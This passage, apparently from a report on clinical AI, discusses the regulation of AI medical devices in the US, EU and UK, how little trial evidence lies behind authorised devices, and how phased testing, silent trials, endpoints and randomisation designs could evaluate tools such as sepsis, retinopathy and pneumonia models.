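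In 2022 Epic released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The new version no longer uses doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the earlier model was partly predicting what the doctor had concluded.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) measured how much such clues mattered to the original model. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, which is when a warning would be most useful.

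FDA does review some software of this kind. In April 2024 it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through its De Novo pathway. Two products that do much the same job can therefore reach the same ward after very different scrutiny.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union has no close equivalent of the American exemption for decision support. Under its Medical Device Regulation, a notified body must normally review software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A hospital may build and use its own device without a CE mark only if no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, and it must document its reasons.

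The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a second set of duties. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's review. The maker must then show that its data represent the intended patients, keep logs, and design the product so that people can oversee and override it. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission later proposed a delay to August 2028. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal protection.

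Intended purpose matters as much in Europe as in the United States. Khan and Saeed give the example of a company that turns one foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, into two products. The one that drafts a doctor's letters is probably not a medical device, but the one that assesses patients' symptoms and tells them how urgently to seek care probably is, and counts as high-risk. They also note that a product can satisfy all these laws without anyone having shown that it is a good use of a health service's money.

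Great Britain still relies mainly on regulations from 2002, which follow an older EU directive. Under them, a maker can often put decision-support software in the lowest risk class and certify it without outside review. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, plans to move more software into higher classes. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. In September 2025, the government set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

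### How many authorised devices have trials behind them?

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, tried to count the trials behind every AI device that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a trial in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register. Twelve of the 34 had results posted there.

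In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate endpoint. Three trials measured how care was delivered, such as the time a task took. Only three measured outcomes that directly affect patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. Many of the trials were also small, and nine had fewer than 100 participants.

The count is probably too low because of how the team linked devices to studies. A program collected trial registration numbers from the summaries that FDA publishes for 510(k) devices, and reviewers checked them by hand. This method could easily miss a registered trial that the summary did not mention, and the team could not open every summary in full. The team also ran an automated search of the medical literature for device names paired with outcomes such as death or readmission, which would miss a paper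 that called the product by another name.

Trials that begin after clearance are especially likely to be missing, because the summary predates them. Universities and hospitals run many such trials, yet companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials the team found. The radiology count, three trials for 1,059 devices, also looks suspiciously low. A method based on clearance summaries could miss even MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast screening with more than 100,000 women, which tested a product that FDA had already cleared.

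In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed FDA's summaries for 691 devices authorised by July 2023. Six summaries cited a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes. These counts only partly support the census, because both teams relied on FDA's summaries and would miss many of the same trials. Nearly half of the summaries, 323, did not give a study design. Of the 305 that reported when the data were collected, 252 included only data collected before the study began. Among summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300.

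A device without a registered trial may still have some evidence, usually a test on stored data. That is a reasonable standard for some products. A program that removes noise from a scan, for example, may not need a trial to show that patients live longer. The census also didn't compare AI devices with devices without AI. Since 510(k) rarely requires a trial of any device, AI products may have no less evidence than other devices.

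The main finding holds despite these objections. Even if the team had missed nine out of every ten trials with patient outcomes, the true number would be about 30, or 2% of the devices. FDA can also see evidence that companies do not publish, which is unavailable to a hospital choosing between two products.

### IDx-DR and what a good accuracy trial looks like

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, often without early symptoms, and eventually cause blindness. Many people with diabetes miss the eye examinations that would detect this damage. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, uses photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary doctor's office to decide whether a patient should see an eye specialist. No clinician interprets the images before the patient gets a result, so the software's accuracy matters a great deal.

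Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The company could not change the software once the trial began. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff with no experience of eye photography operated the system after a short standard training course. Professional photographers also took more detailed images of every participant's eyes, and an independent reading centre graded them without seeing the software's result.

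The trial's targets, set in advance, were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5% for disease that was more than mild.

| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system also produced a usable result for 96% of the patients whose detailed images the reading centre could grade. Specificity was clearly above its target. Sensitivity exceeded its target by a smaller margin, and its confidence interval includes values somewhat below 85%. About 24% of the trial's participants had the disease. Among 1,000 similar patients, the system would refer about 280 to a specialist, three quarters of them correctly, and miss about 30 who needed a referral.

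FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, through its De Novo pathway in April 2018. Every participant in the IDx-DR trial had both IDx-DR and the reference test, so the trial could measure accuracy without randomisation. It could not show whether IDx-DR saved anyone's sight, but earlier trials had shown that treating advanced retinopathy prevents blindness. Accuracy is therefore a better surrogate for patient benefit here than in many other conditions.

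In the census, a trial like this would count as a study of a surrogate endpoint, not as one of the three with patient outcomes. It is still much stronger evidence than a test on 300 stored scans, because the intended users operated the finished product on new patients in the place where it would be used. The Michigan researchers had to do part of this testing for Epic's model themselves, using scores from a working hospital, and only after the model was in wide use.

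### Do devices with better evidence get recalled less?

If testing before sale catches faults, well-tested devices should need fewer recalls. Two research teams have looked for this pattern in largely the same set of FDA-authorised AI devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared devices with and without reported clinical validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the time from authorisation to recall.

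| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Group with weaker evidence | No reported validation | Missing information on clinical studies |
| Estimated effect on recall | Odds ratio 2.8 | Hazard ratio 1.39 |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

An odds ratio of 2.8 means that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation. A hazard ratio of 1.39 means that, at any given time, devices with missing information were recalled at a 39% higher rate than devices with a reported study. The second interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference, or even slightly fewer recalls. Ren and colleagues still report an increased risk because they had decided to do so whenever their model gave at least an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, which is a lenient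 standard.

The two datasets look more alike before any adjustment. In Ren and colleagues' data, recalls affected 7.8% of devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. Much of that gap may come from the kind of product. Recalls affected 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, such as scanners, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Hardware can fail in ways that have nothing to do with AI. The recalls that Lin and colleagues catalogued included one for a faulty locking mechanism and one for a lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. If scanner makers rely on bench tests more often than makers of standalone software do, their products will have fewer clinical studies and more recalls, even if the studies don't prevent recalls.

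Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether a device included hardware and Lee and colleagues did not, which could explain part of the difference between their estimates. Ren and colleagues also used a statistical method designed to shrink weak effects towards zero, and with only 43 recalled devices it is hard to establish either a large effect or the absence of one.

Lee and colleagues also counted tests on stored data as validation, so their result is not specifically about trials. Among recalled devices, those with prospective studies averaged 2.0 recalls each, those tested only on stored data averaged 1.9, and those with no reported validation averaged 3.4. If anything, this suggests that some testing is better than none, but it doesn't show that a trial is better than a test on stored data. Both teams also relied on public documents, so some devices in the "no validation" group may have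 had studies that their makers never described.

Recalls also depend on someone finding the fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Their products may have been worse, or more widely used, so that more people had a chance to notice a problem. A company that monitors its products carefully may also recall some that another company would leave on sale.

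A better study would compare two similar types of product before and after a rule required clinical testing for only one of them. It would count missed diagnoses and injuries as well as recalls, because recalls alone would not have exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model, which was running as Epic had designed it.

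## What would drug-style trial phases look like for an AI system?

If hospitals tested AI in stages, as companies test drugs, the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model would have come before hundreds of hospitals switched the model on. *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* (van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues, 2023) found 20 publications with frameworks for bringing AI into clinical care, in a search up to November 2022, but concluded that hospitals had no widely accepted equivalent of the stepwise process for new drugs. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, described in a later section, proposes testing generative AI in steps.

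### Three schemes that borrow the phases

Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, set out phases 0 to 4 for AI alongside the matching stages for drugs and devices. All the researchers worked for IBM, which sold clinical AI at the time. In 2025 Jacqueline You and four colleagues proposed four phases for hospitals: safety, efficacy, effectiveness compared with existing care, and monitoring. Anbil and Khot (2026), in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*, describe these four phases with examples. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who counted the trials behind FDA-authorised AI devices, proposed three phases arranged around FDA clearance.

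| | Park and colleagues | You and colleagues | Abulibdeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on past data | Phases 0 and 1 | Phase 1 | Phase 0, before clearance |
| Live data, output hidden | No separate stage | Phases 1 and 2 | No separate stage |
| Early use in real care | Phase 2 | Phase 2 at the earliest, mostly phase 3 | Phase 1, around clearance, at least 500 people |
| Large trial | Phase 3 | Phase 3 | Phase 2, after clearance, at least 2,000 people |
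| Surveillance | Phase 4 | Phase 4 | Continuous, with no phase number |
| Who would enforce it | Nobody in particular | Hospitals | FDA, insurers and the World Health Organization |

Proposals number the phases differently, so a company could truthfully say its product had "passed phase 2" after a small pilot, a test in which no doctor saw the AI's output, or a trial with 2,000 patients. The names can also mislead. You et al. call their second phase "efficacy", which in a drug trial means an effect on patients. But according to Anbil and Khot, the AI typically runs in the background during this phase, so the phase can show only accuracy.

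The schemes also differ in who could enforce them. Park and colleagues call evaluation an ethical responsibility of people who work in medical informatics, and advise developers not to evaluate their own tools in the later phases. You and colleagues address hospitals, which can refuse to switch a product on. Their scheme therefore covers models that hospitals build themselves and other software that FDA never reviews. But every hospital would have to do its own evaluation or trust another's results, and large academic centres are much better equipped to do this than small hospitals.

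Abulibdeh and colleagues mainly address regulators and payers. They want the FDA to make companies register prospective trials before clearance for class II and III devices, and insurers to pay according to proven benefit. They also want the World Health Organization to require local testing before a product enters a new country, although it can only advise governments. The FDA requirement would not cover decision-support software exempt from device law, or general chatbots.

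Drug law requires the large trial before sale, whereas Abulibdeh and colleagues place it after clearance. They have a practical reason to avoid a long wait, because the company may have replaced the tested version by the time a trial ends. But they also write that outcome testing should come before "widespread deployment". Both can happen only if hospitals limit their use of the product until the trial ends, and clearance doesn't require them to. A company already selling its product also has less reason to finish a trial that might embarrass it.

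The fixed patient numbers are hard to defend as well. The argument for 500 patients is that about three quarters of existing trials were smaller, which does not show that 500 is enough. *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts a staged scheme first written for new surgical operations, rejects fixed numbers because a model trained on millions of past records may still have no evidence from live use. The paper instead bases a product's stage on factors such as its risk, the variety of hospitals where it was tested and how common the outcome is.

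### A pneumonia tool and its first test

Suppose a company has built a tool that flags likely pneumonia on chest X-rays taken in emergency departments. The doctor on duty sees the flag beside the image and decides whether to prescribe antibiotics. The stopping rules below are examples of what the company and a hospital might agree on in advance.

The retrospective test measures how well the tool recognises pneumonia in images from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. The company freezes the software and collects past X-rays from several such hospitals, taking every eligible patient in turn so that nobody can pick the easy cases. Radiologists who cannot see the tool's flags decide which patients had pneumonia, using later scans and records where they exist. If sensitivity is below 85% at any hospital, the company returns to development.

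*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* shows why the hospitals must be new. The researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients from two hospital systems, varying only how much more common pneumonia was in one system than in the other. They then measured how often a model ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it. On test images from the same two systems, the model trained on balanced data did so 74% of the time, and the model trained on the most lopsided data did so 90% of the time. The lopsided data gave no such advantage at a third hospital system. The models had apparently learned to tell which hospital an image came from, which helps predict pneumonia only as long as the hospitals stay the same.

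Even a model that has learned the right signs can disappoint in use, for the same reason as the cancer screening test described earlier: few of the people tested are ill. Developers often test on a set in which about half the images show disease, because that gives them plenty of cases. In an emergency department, perhaps 5% of the patients who have a chest X-ray have pneumonia. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the flags for 1,000 patients would be:

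| | Test set | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 500 | 50 |
| True flags | 450 | 45 |
| False flags | 50 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 32% |

A doctor who had read that nine in ten flags were right would find that two in three were wrong.

Products in use show the same effect. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of software that detects bleeding in the brain, estimates that 40% to 50% of alerts are false when emergency departments use the software on unselected patients.

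Test sets can also make a tool's sensitivity look higher than it would be in a clinic. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that companies' test images may be of better quality and show more obvious disease than those a clinic sees. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* tested a commercial product on 784 emergency patients and found 76% sensitivity for lung opacity, the cloudy patch that pneumonia often causes, compared with 71% for a radiology resident. So the 90% sensitivity assumed for the pneumonia tool is generous.

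### Shadow deployment

In shadow deployment, also called a silent trial, the tool runs on live X-rays while the people giving care cannot see its flags. This tests whether it performs as well on the hospital's current patients and equipment as it did on old images. Three months in a department that takes 40 chest X-rays a day would yield about 3,600 images, about 180 of them from patients with pneumonia. That length is realistic, since *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* found that silent evaluations lasted 4.4 months on average among groups that had introduced models to predict which hospital patients would deteriorate.

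*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a children's hospital in Toronto tested a model at this stage. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which infants would need surgery for a blockage. On held-back images from the original collection, it ranked an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one 90% of the time. In the silent trial, on 523 kidneys, this fell to 50%, no better than chance. At the threshold the team had chosen, the model labelled every kidney as obstructed.

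Most of the problem came from the image format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, a difference no clinician would notice. When the team converted the new images to JPEG before giving them to the model, the figure rose to about 85%. The team had first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different mix of left and right kidneys, but adjusting for age and side barely helped.

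Because the researchers had found that fix by experimenting on the same 523 kidneys, they needed new patients to confirm it. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it ranked pairs correctly 91% of the time. It caught 97% of obstructed kidneys but wrongly flagged nearly half of the others. None of this affected any child's care. If testing had begun with live use, families would have been exposed to a model that recommended surgery for everyone.

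The value of a silent trial depends on how well it checks which patients were really ill. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as sensitivity, but far fewer described checking the output against what was wrong with the patients. If the hospital checked only the images that the pneumonia tool flagged, it would find the false alarms but none of the missed cases. A small random sample of the unflagged patients could also fail to find them. About five of the 860 unflagged patients in every 1,000 would have pneumonia, so a sample of 100 would more likely than not include none of them. The hospital needs a larger sample, or a way to trace patients who return with pneumonia a few days later.

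Shadow deployment is also the time to test the tool on images that might make it fail. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends that, before any live use, teams run documented tests on inputs such as scans distorted by metal implants. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation of software that looks for abnormalities on chest X-rays. The team used its shadow results to choose settings and prepare the safety documents for going live.

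The hospital would end the pneumonia test early if the tool gave no result for more than one image in 20, and would not go live if sensitivity was below 85% or fewer than a quarter of the flags were right. It also has to decide beforehand how to handle hidden flags that correctly identify pneumonia the doctor missed, because a research team that looks at them only months later cannot help those patients. A radiologist outside the care team could review the flags each day and phone the department about any dangerous miss, though this would make the trial slightly less silent.

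### Supervised use by a few clinicians

Nothing so far has tested what doctors do when they see a flag. Park and colleagues suggest starting with simulated cases, which can reveal that users trust the tool too much or are overloaded with information. Then a handful of emergency doctors at one hospital use the tool on real patients. One doctor starts a week before the others, just as researchers now give a high-risk new drug to one volunteer first. Each doctor records a reading before and after the flag appears. A radiologist reads every image the same day, so that a mistake lasts hours instead of weeks.

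When doctors review the tool's flags, its effect on patients depends on which flags they accept. Suppose doctors working without the tool find 40 of the 50 pneumonias among 1,000 patients, and the tool flags eight of the ten they miss. If they accept half of those eight flags, the tool adds four diagnoses, although it correctly flagged 45 cases. If they also accept a tenth of the 95 false flags, nine or ten people without pneumonia may get antibiotics they don't need. Nobody can work out these acceptance rates from the tool's accuracy.

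The hospital pauses the study if a patient is seriously harmed after a doctor follows a wrong output. It ends the study if doctors change right readings to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The two-step recording may make doctors rely on the tool less than they would on an ordinary night shift, because they have already committed to an answer.

### The comparative trial, and afterwards

The comparative trial tests whether patients do better when their doctors have the tool. Park and colleagues stress that it should compare doctors with the tool to doctors without it. Many laboratory studies instead compare the software with the doctors, which matters only if the software will replace them.

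A trial could randomly assign patients to have their X-rays read with or without the AI's flags. But a doctor who sees flags for half of the patients may start to read the other half differently, which would make the comparison less reliable. The trial could instead randomly assign whole hospitals to one group or the other. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital eventually gets the tool, at a randomly chosen time. This appeals to hospitals that already expect a benefit, but it costs more, and the analysis has to account for anything else that changed over the same months.

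The company does not change the software during the trial. An independent committee reviews the results on dates set in advance and can stop the trial if patients in the tool group are doing clearly worse or a benefit has become very unlikely.

If the tool passes, the hospital keeps it under surveillance to check whether it still works as scanners, patients and diseases change. Park and colleagues compare this to watching an antibiotic for resistance. Counting flags is easy, but a rise in the count can have more than one cause. At 5% prevalence, the pneumonia tool flags 14% of X-rays, and a third of those flags are right. If pneumonia cases double in a bad winter, it will flag 18%, and half of those flags will be right. A change in scanner settings could produce the same rise without any extra pneumonia. Radiologists therefore have to recheck a sample of images every month, including unflagged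 ones. The hospital decides in advance what sensitivity is too low and names the person who will switch the tool off.

### How well does each term carry over?

Park and colleagues compare finding the right dose to setting the threshold at which the tool raises a flag, and the comparison works well. A stricter threshold might give the pneumonia tool 80% sensitivity and 96% specificity. In 1,000 emergency patients, it would then raise 40 true flags and 38 false ones, so about half its flags would be correct. But it would miss ten pneumonias instead of five. As with a drug, the best setting depends on how bad each kind of error is.

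The proposed counterpart to drug toxicity is biased or wrong output. The match is loose, because a toxic drug injures the person who takes it, while a wrong output does harm only if someone acts on it. Bias can also concentrate the harm in one group of patients while the average looks fine, so the early phases need to report results separately for different groups.

**Purity.** Park and colleagues call data the main "ingredient" of AI and want developers to first check it for errors, gaps and unrepresentative samples. A drug company controls its ingredients until the drug is packaged, but a clinical AI takes in new data at every hospital. The Toronto model failed because of the files it received after training, so a purity check before release would have found nothing wrong.

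An AI tool's side effects may include doctors trusting it too much, ignoring it after too many false alarms, or losing time to it. A drug's side effects mostly fall on the person taking it, but these can also reach people the tool never flagged, such as a patient who waits longer because the radiologist is checking 95 false alarms.

Shadow deployment has no counterpart in drug testing, because a person can't take a drug without it acting on the body. It lets developers test an AI system on the people it is meant for, in the intended setting, at almost no risk to the patients, whereas a drug company at the same stage can test only on animals and cells.

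The most important thing the drug model leaves out is the person using the AI system. Doctors choose a drug's dose and patients forget to take it, but a swallowed pill works by the same chemistry in the next hospital as in the trial. An AI system's flag affects a patient only through somebody's decision, so a good result among experienced emergency doctors may not hold in a clinic where a nurse works alone at night. Products such as IDx-DR are an exception because they give a result without a clinician's interpretation. For other systems, surgery may be a closer model than drugs, since the result of an operation also depends on who performs it and how practised they are. This supports the approach in *From scanner to scalpel*.

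Phased testing also depends on the product staying the same from one stage to the next. Park and colleagues concede that a system that keeps learning may need to repeat several phases at once. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes letting the system adapt during the trial while researchers monitor it continuously. This suits software better but makes it harder to tell which version produced the result.

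### What the reporting guidelines add

Researchers agree more on how to describe these studies than on which ones to require. Van der Vegt and colleagues match the existing guidelines to the stages. TRIPOD, a guideline for studies of prediction models, covers the retrospective test and the silent trial. DECIDE-AI covers the small pilot in live care, and CONSORT-AI covers the large trial. SPIRIT-AI, set out in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, applies before a trial starts and lists 15 items to add to the usual contents of a trial protocol.

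DECIDE-AI treats clinicians as study subjects alongside patients. Researchers report who the users were, what training they had, and how often they departed from the AI's advice. Researchers may modify the system during a pilot as long as they report each change and when they made it.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) explains the 14 items that CONSORT-AI adds to the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. Researchers must state the software version, how its output contributed to decisions, and the results of any error analysis, or why they did none. They must also list the criteria for excluding data separately from those for excluding patients. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* illustrates this with a trial of software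 for knee X-rays. Similarly, if the pneumonia trial excluded blurred chest X-rays from portable machines, its result would not cover the sickest patients, who often cannot stand for a better image. CONSORT-AI does not cover systems that learn continuously, because the group that developed it knew of no real examples in healthcare in 2020.

These guidelines cover how researchers report a trial. A trial can satisfy every item even if it was badly designed or found that the tool harms patients. Journals can require a completed checklist before publication, but a company that never publishes can ignore it, and following the guidelines doesn't authorize anyone to sell or use a product.

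The silent trial is the least settled stage. It has no formal guidelines of its own, and researchers do not agree on what to call it, according to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*. A group called Project CANAIRI is now writing guidelines. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, who also worked on the Toronto kidney study, says in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that silent trials should eventually become mandatory.

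## What should a trial of clinical AI measure, and how large must it be?

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* describes the usual reasoning that preventing these beats should prevent deaths, because an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Nobody knew whether the drugs prevented deaths until the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987.

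The investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Every patient first tried one or more of three drugs. Only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed, 1,727 of the first 2,309 recruits, entered the main trial. The investigators then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, according to *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped giving both drugs. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, FDA had approved flecainide in 1985 for a more dangerous rhythm disorder, and a later trial of the third drug also ended early because of deaths.

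The investigators randomised only people whose extra heartbeats a drug had suppressed. Everyone in the drug group had therefore already met the surrogate endpoint, but the drugs more than doubled their death rate.

Diagnostic accuracy is the usual surrogate endpoint for clinical AI. It is even less directly tied to patient outcomes than a count of heartbeats, because it measures the tool's output before anyone has acted on it. But a correct diagnosis can't be toxic the way a drug can, so an accurate tool is more likely to fail to help patients than to kill them.

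An accurate clinical AI model can still do harm. Suppose a model correctly predicts that patients with a certain tumour will do badly, and doctors respond by withholding a treatment that would have helped them. More of these patients then do badly, so the model still looks accurate, and a hospital that checked only accuracy would judge it a success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows mathematically that this can happen without extreme assumptions about how well the treatment works.

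### From a correct output to a healthier patient

A correct output helps a patient only if someone notices it and changes a decision because of it, and the new decision leads to effective treatment in time. In the pneumonia example from the previous section, the tool added only four diagnoses among 1,000 patients. If treatment saves one in ten of these newly diagnosed patients, the tool prevents one death for every 2,500 people X-rayed.

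*Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) describes trials in which one of these steps failed. In one, PET scans identified lung cancer patients whose disease had spread too far for surgery to help, but surgeons still opened just as many patients' chests because they wanted to confirm the scans for themselves. In another, a rapid genetic test could help tell viral from bacterial chest infections, but doctors waited for the slower bacterial results before choosing a treatment. Even when doctors act on a result, the extra treatment may not help. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* (Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson) discusses a more sensitive test for blood clots that found more clots but made no difference to how patients fared.

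Sometimes every step works. Doctors who examined the bladder with a fluorescence technique found and treated more early cancers, and fewer cancers came back.

Researchers may not be able to infer a test's effect on patients from changes in doctors' decisions. *Systematic review of the effects of care* cites an analysis of many randomised trials of tests in which the two did not correlate. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks argue in *Test-treatment RCTs* that this analysis wrongly assumed that tests affect health only through their accuracy. A test can also help by being quicker or less invasive, or do harm by worrying people. Another likely reason for the lack of correlation is that most such trials are too small to measure effects on patients well. Of 41 randomised trials of diagnostic tests that reported deaths, only one found a statistically significant difference.

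Trials should therefore record the steps between the AI's output and the patient's outcome, as well as the outcome itself. The PET researchers recorded what surgeons did after each scan, so they could tell that the scans were accurate and the problem was the plan for using them. Without such records, a disappointing result is hard to interpret. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* reviewed ten studies with mixed results and could not establish whether the model, the patients or low uptake was the cause.

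A trial also tests how a hospital uses the software. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Sepsis Watch, a hospital warning system that relied heavily on nurses assigned to get doctors to respond to its alerts. A hospital that bought the software without assigning nurses to this job would be using an untested system.

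### When accuracy is enough, and what to measure when it isn't

A tool is easiest to evaluate when it gives the same answers as an existing test but is cheaper, quicker or safer. If the two agree on nearly every patient, doctors will treat the same people in the same way, and a long trial would add little. They have to agree on individual patients because two tests with 90% sensitivity can miss different people.

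Accuracy may also be enough if earlier trials have shown that the treatment works in the kind of patient the tool finds. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, warn that a more sensitive test often finds different patients, such as people at an earlier stage of the disease, who may gain less from treatment. In their example, MRI of women with breast cancer reveals small additional tumours that other scans miss. Some women then have more extensive surgery, whose benefit was uncertain when the paper was written, and false alarms lead to some unnecessary mastectomies.

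IDx-DR, the system that screens for diabetic eye disease, comes close to qualifying, but McCradden and colleagues still call its benefit a hypothesis. Some of the people it refers may never reach a specialist. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* adds that a system built to find one disease may miss others. A doctor looking for diabetic damage might also notice a swollen optic nerve. The paper recommends comparing the whole course of care with and without the AI, including who gets treated and how long they wait.

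When accuracy isn't enough, the endpoint should match the benefit the maker claims. If a tool is supposed to save lives, researchers should count deaths. For a tuberculosis tool that is supposed to speed up care, *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* suggests measuring the time from screening to the start of treatment. In breast screening, a useful measure is the number of interval cancers, which appear after a negative result but before the next screening. *ESR Essentials*, from a European society for medical imaging, points out that these can take years to count. Researchers also need to count the harm from false alarms, such as unnecessary antibiotics or biopsies.

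### Randomising patients, doctors or hospitals

Randomising patients is the simplest design and works well for a pill, but seeing an AI tool's output for some patients may change how a doctor treats the others.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models three ways this could happen. People who see the advice only occasionally may ignore it and stick to their habits. People may also run out of capacity to act if it raises too many alarms, or stop trusting it after seeing it make mistakes. The evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations based on court decisions, so it shows how a trial could go wrong but not how often medical trials do. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, more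 than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with the problem.

The error can be large. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice that is right 90% of the time, and doctors without it reach the same answer as the tool for 60% of patients. Doctors who see the advice agree with it 70% of the time at first, and 90% of the time after using it for every patient for months. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, doctors are as likely to agree with the tool when it is wrong as when it is right. The share of right decisions would then rise from 58% without the tool to 82% after long use.

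Suppose each doctor in a trial sees the advice for a random half of their patients. The habit of agreeing with the advice forms only halfway, so when doctors see it, they agree with it 80% of the time and make the right decision 74% of the time. The trial would measure a gain of 16 percentage points, while full use would bring 24. The trial would instead overstate the benefit if false alarms gradually led doctors to ignore the tool, because its doctors would see only half as many false alarms as they would in full use.

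Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, looked for this kind of spillover at a Chinese hospital. They randomised doctors into two groups, then offered a chatbot to a random half of one group's patients before their visits. Over a month and more than 10,000 visits, patients without the chatbot received similar care whichever group their doctor was in. This is only mildly reassuring, because the chatbot advised patients rather than doctors, and only 17% of those offered it used it, or about one in twelve of that group's patients.

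Randomising doctors avoids much of the problem, because each doctor works either with the tool or without it. Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate version, in which some doctors always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it on staggered dates. Doctors who stop after months of use show whether the tool has eroded their own skill. But this design needs many doctors. In simulations where reliance grew as strongly as in the example above, it needed at least about 175 doctors to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising only patients. With weaker effects, it needed more than 3,600.

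Doctors influence their colleagues and compete with them for beds, so researchers may have to randomise whole wards or hospitals. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) recommends randomising surgeons or hospitals because one surgeon working in both arms would blur the comparison. A doctor in the comparison group could still consult a chatbot on a phone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such unsanctioned use among the main threats to a trial and advises researchers to monitor it.

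In a stepped-wedge trial, hospitals start using the tool in random order. Researchers can compare each hospital with its own past and with hospitals still waiting to start. They can use the waiting hospitals to identify changes that would have happened anyway, such as the effects of a mild flu season.

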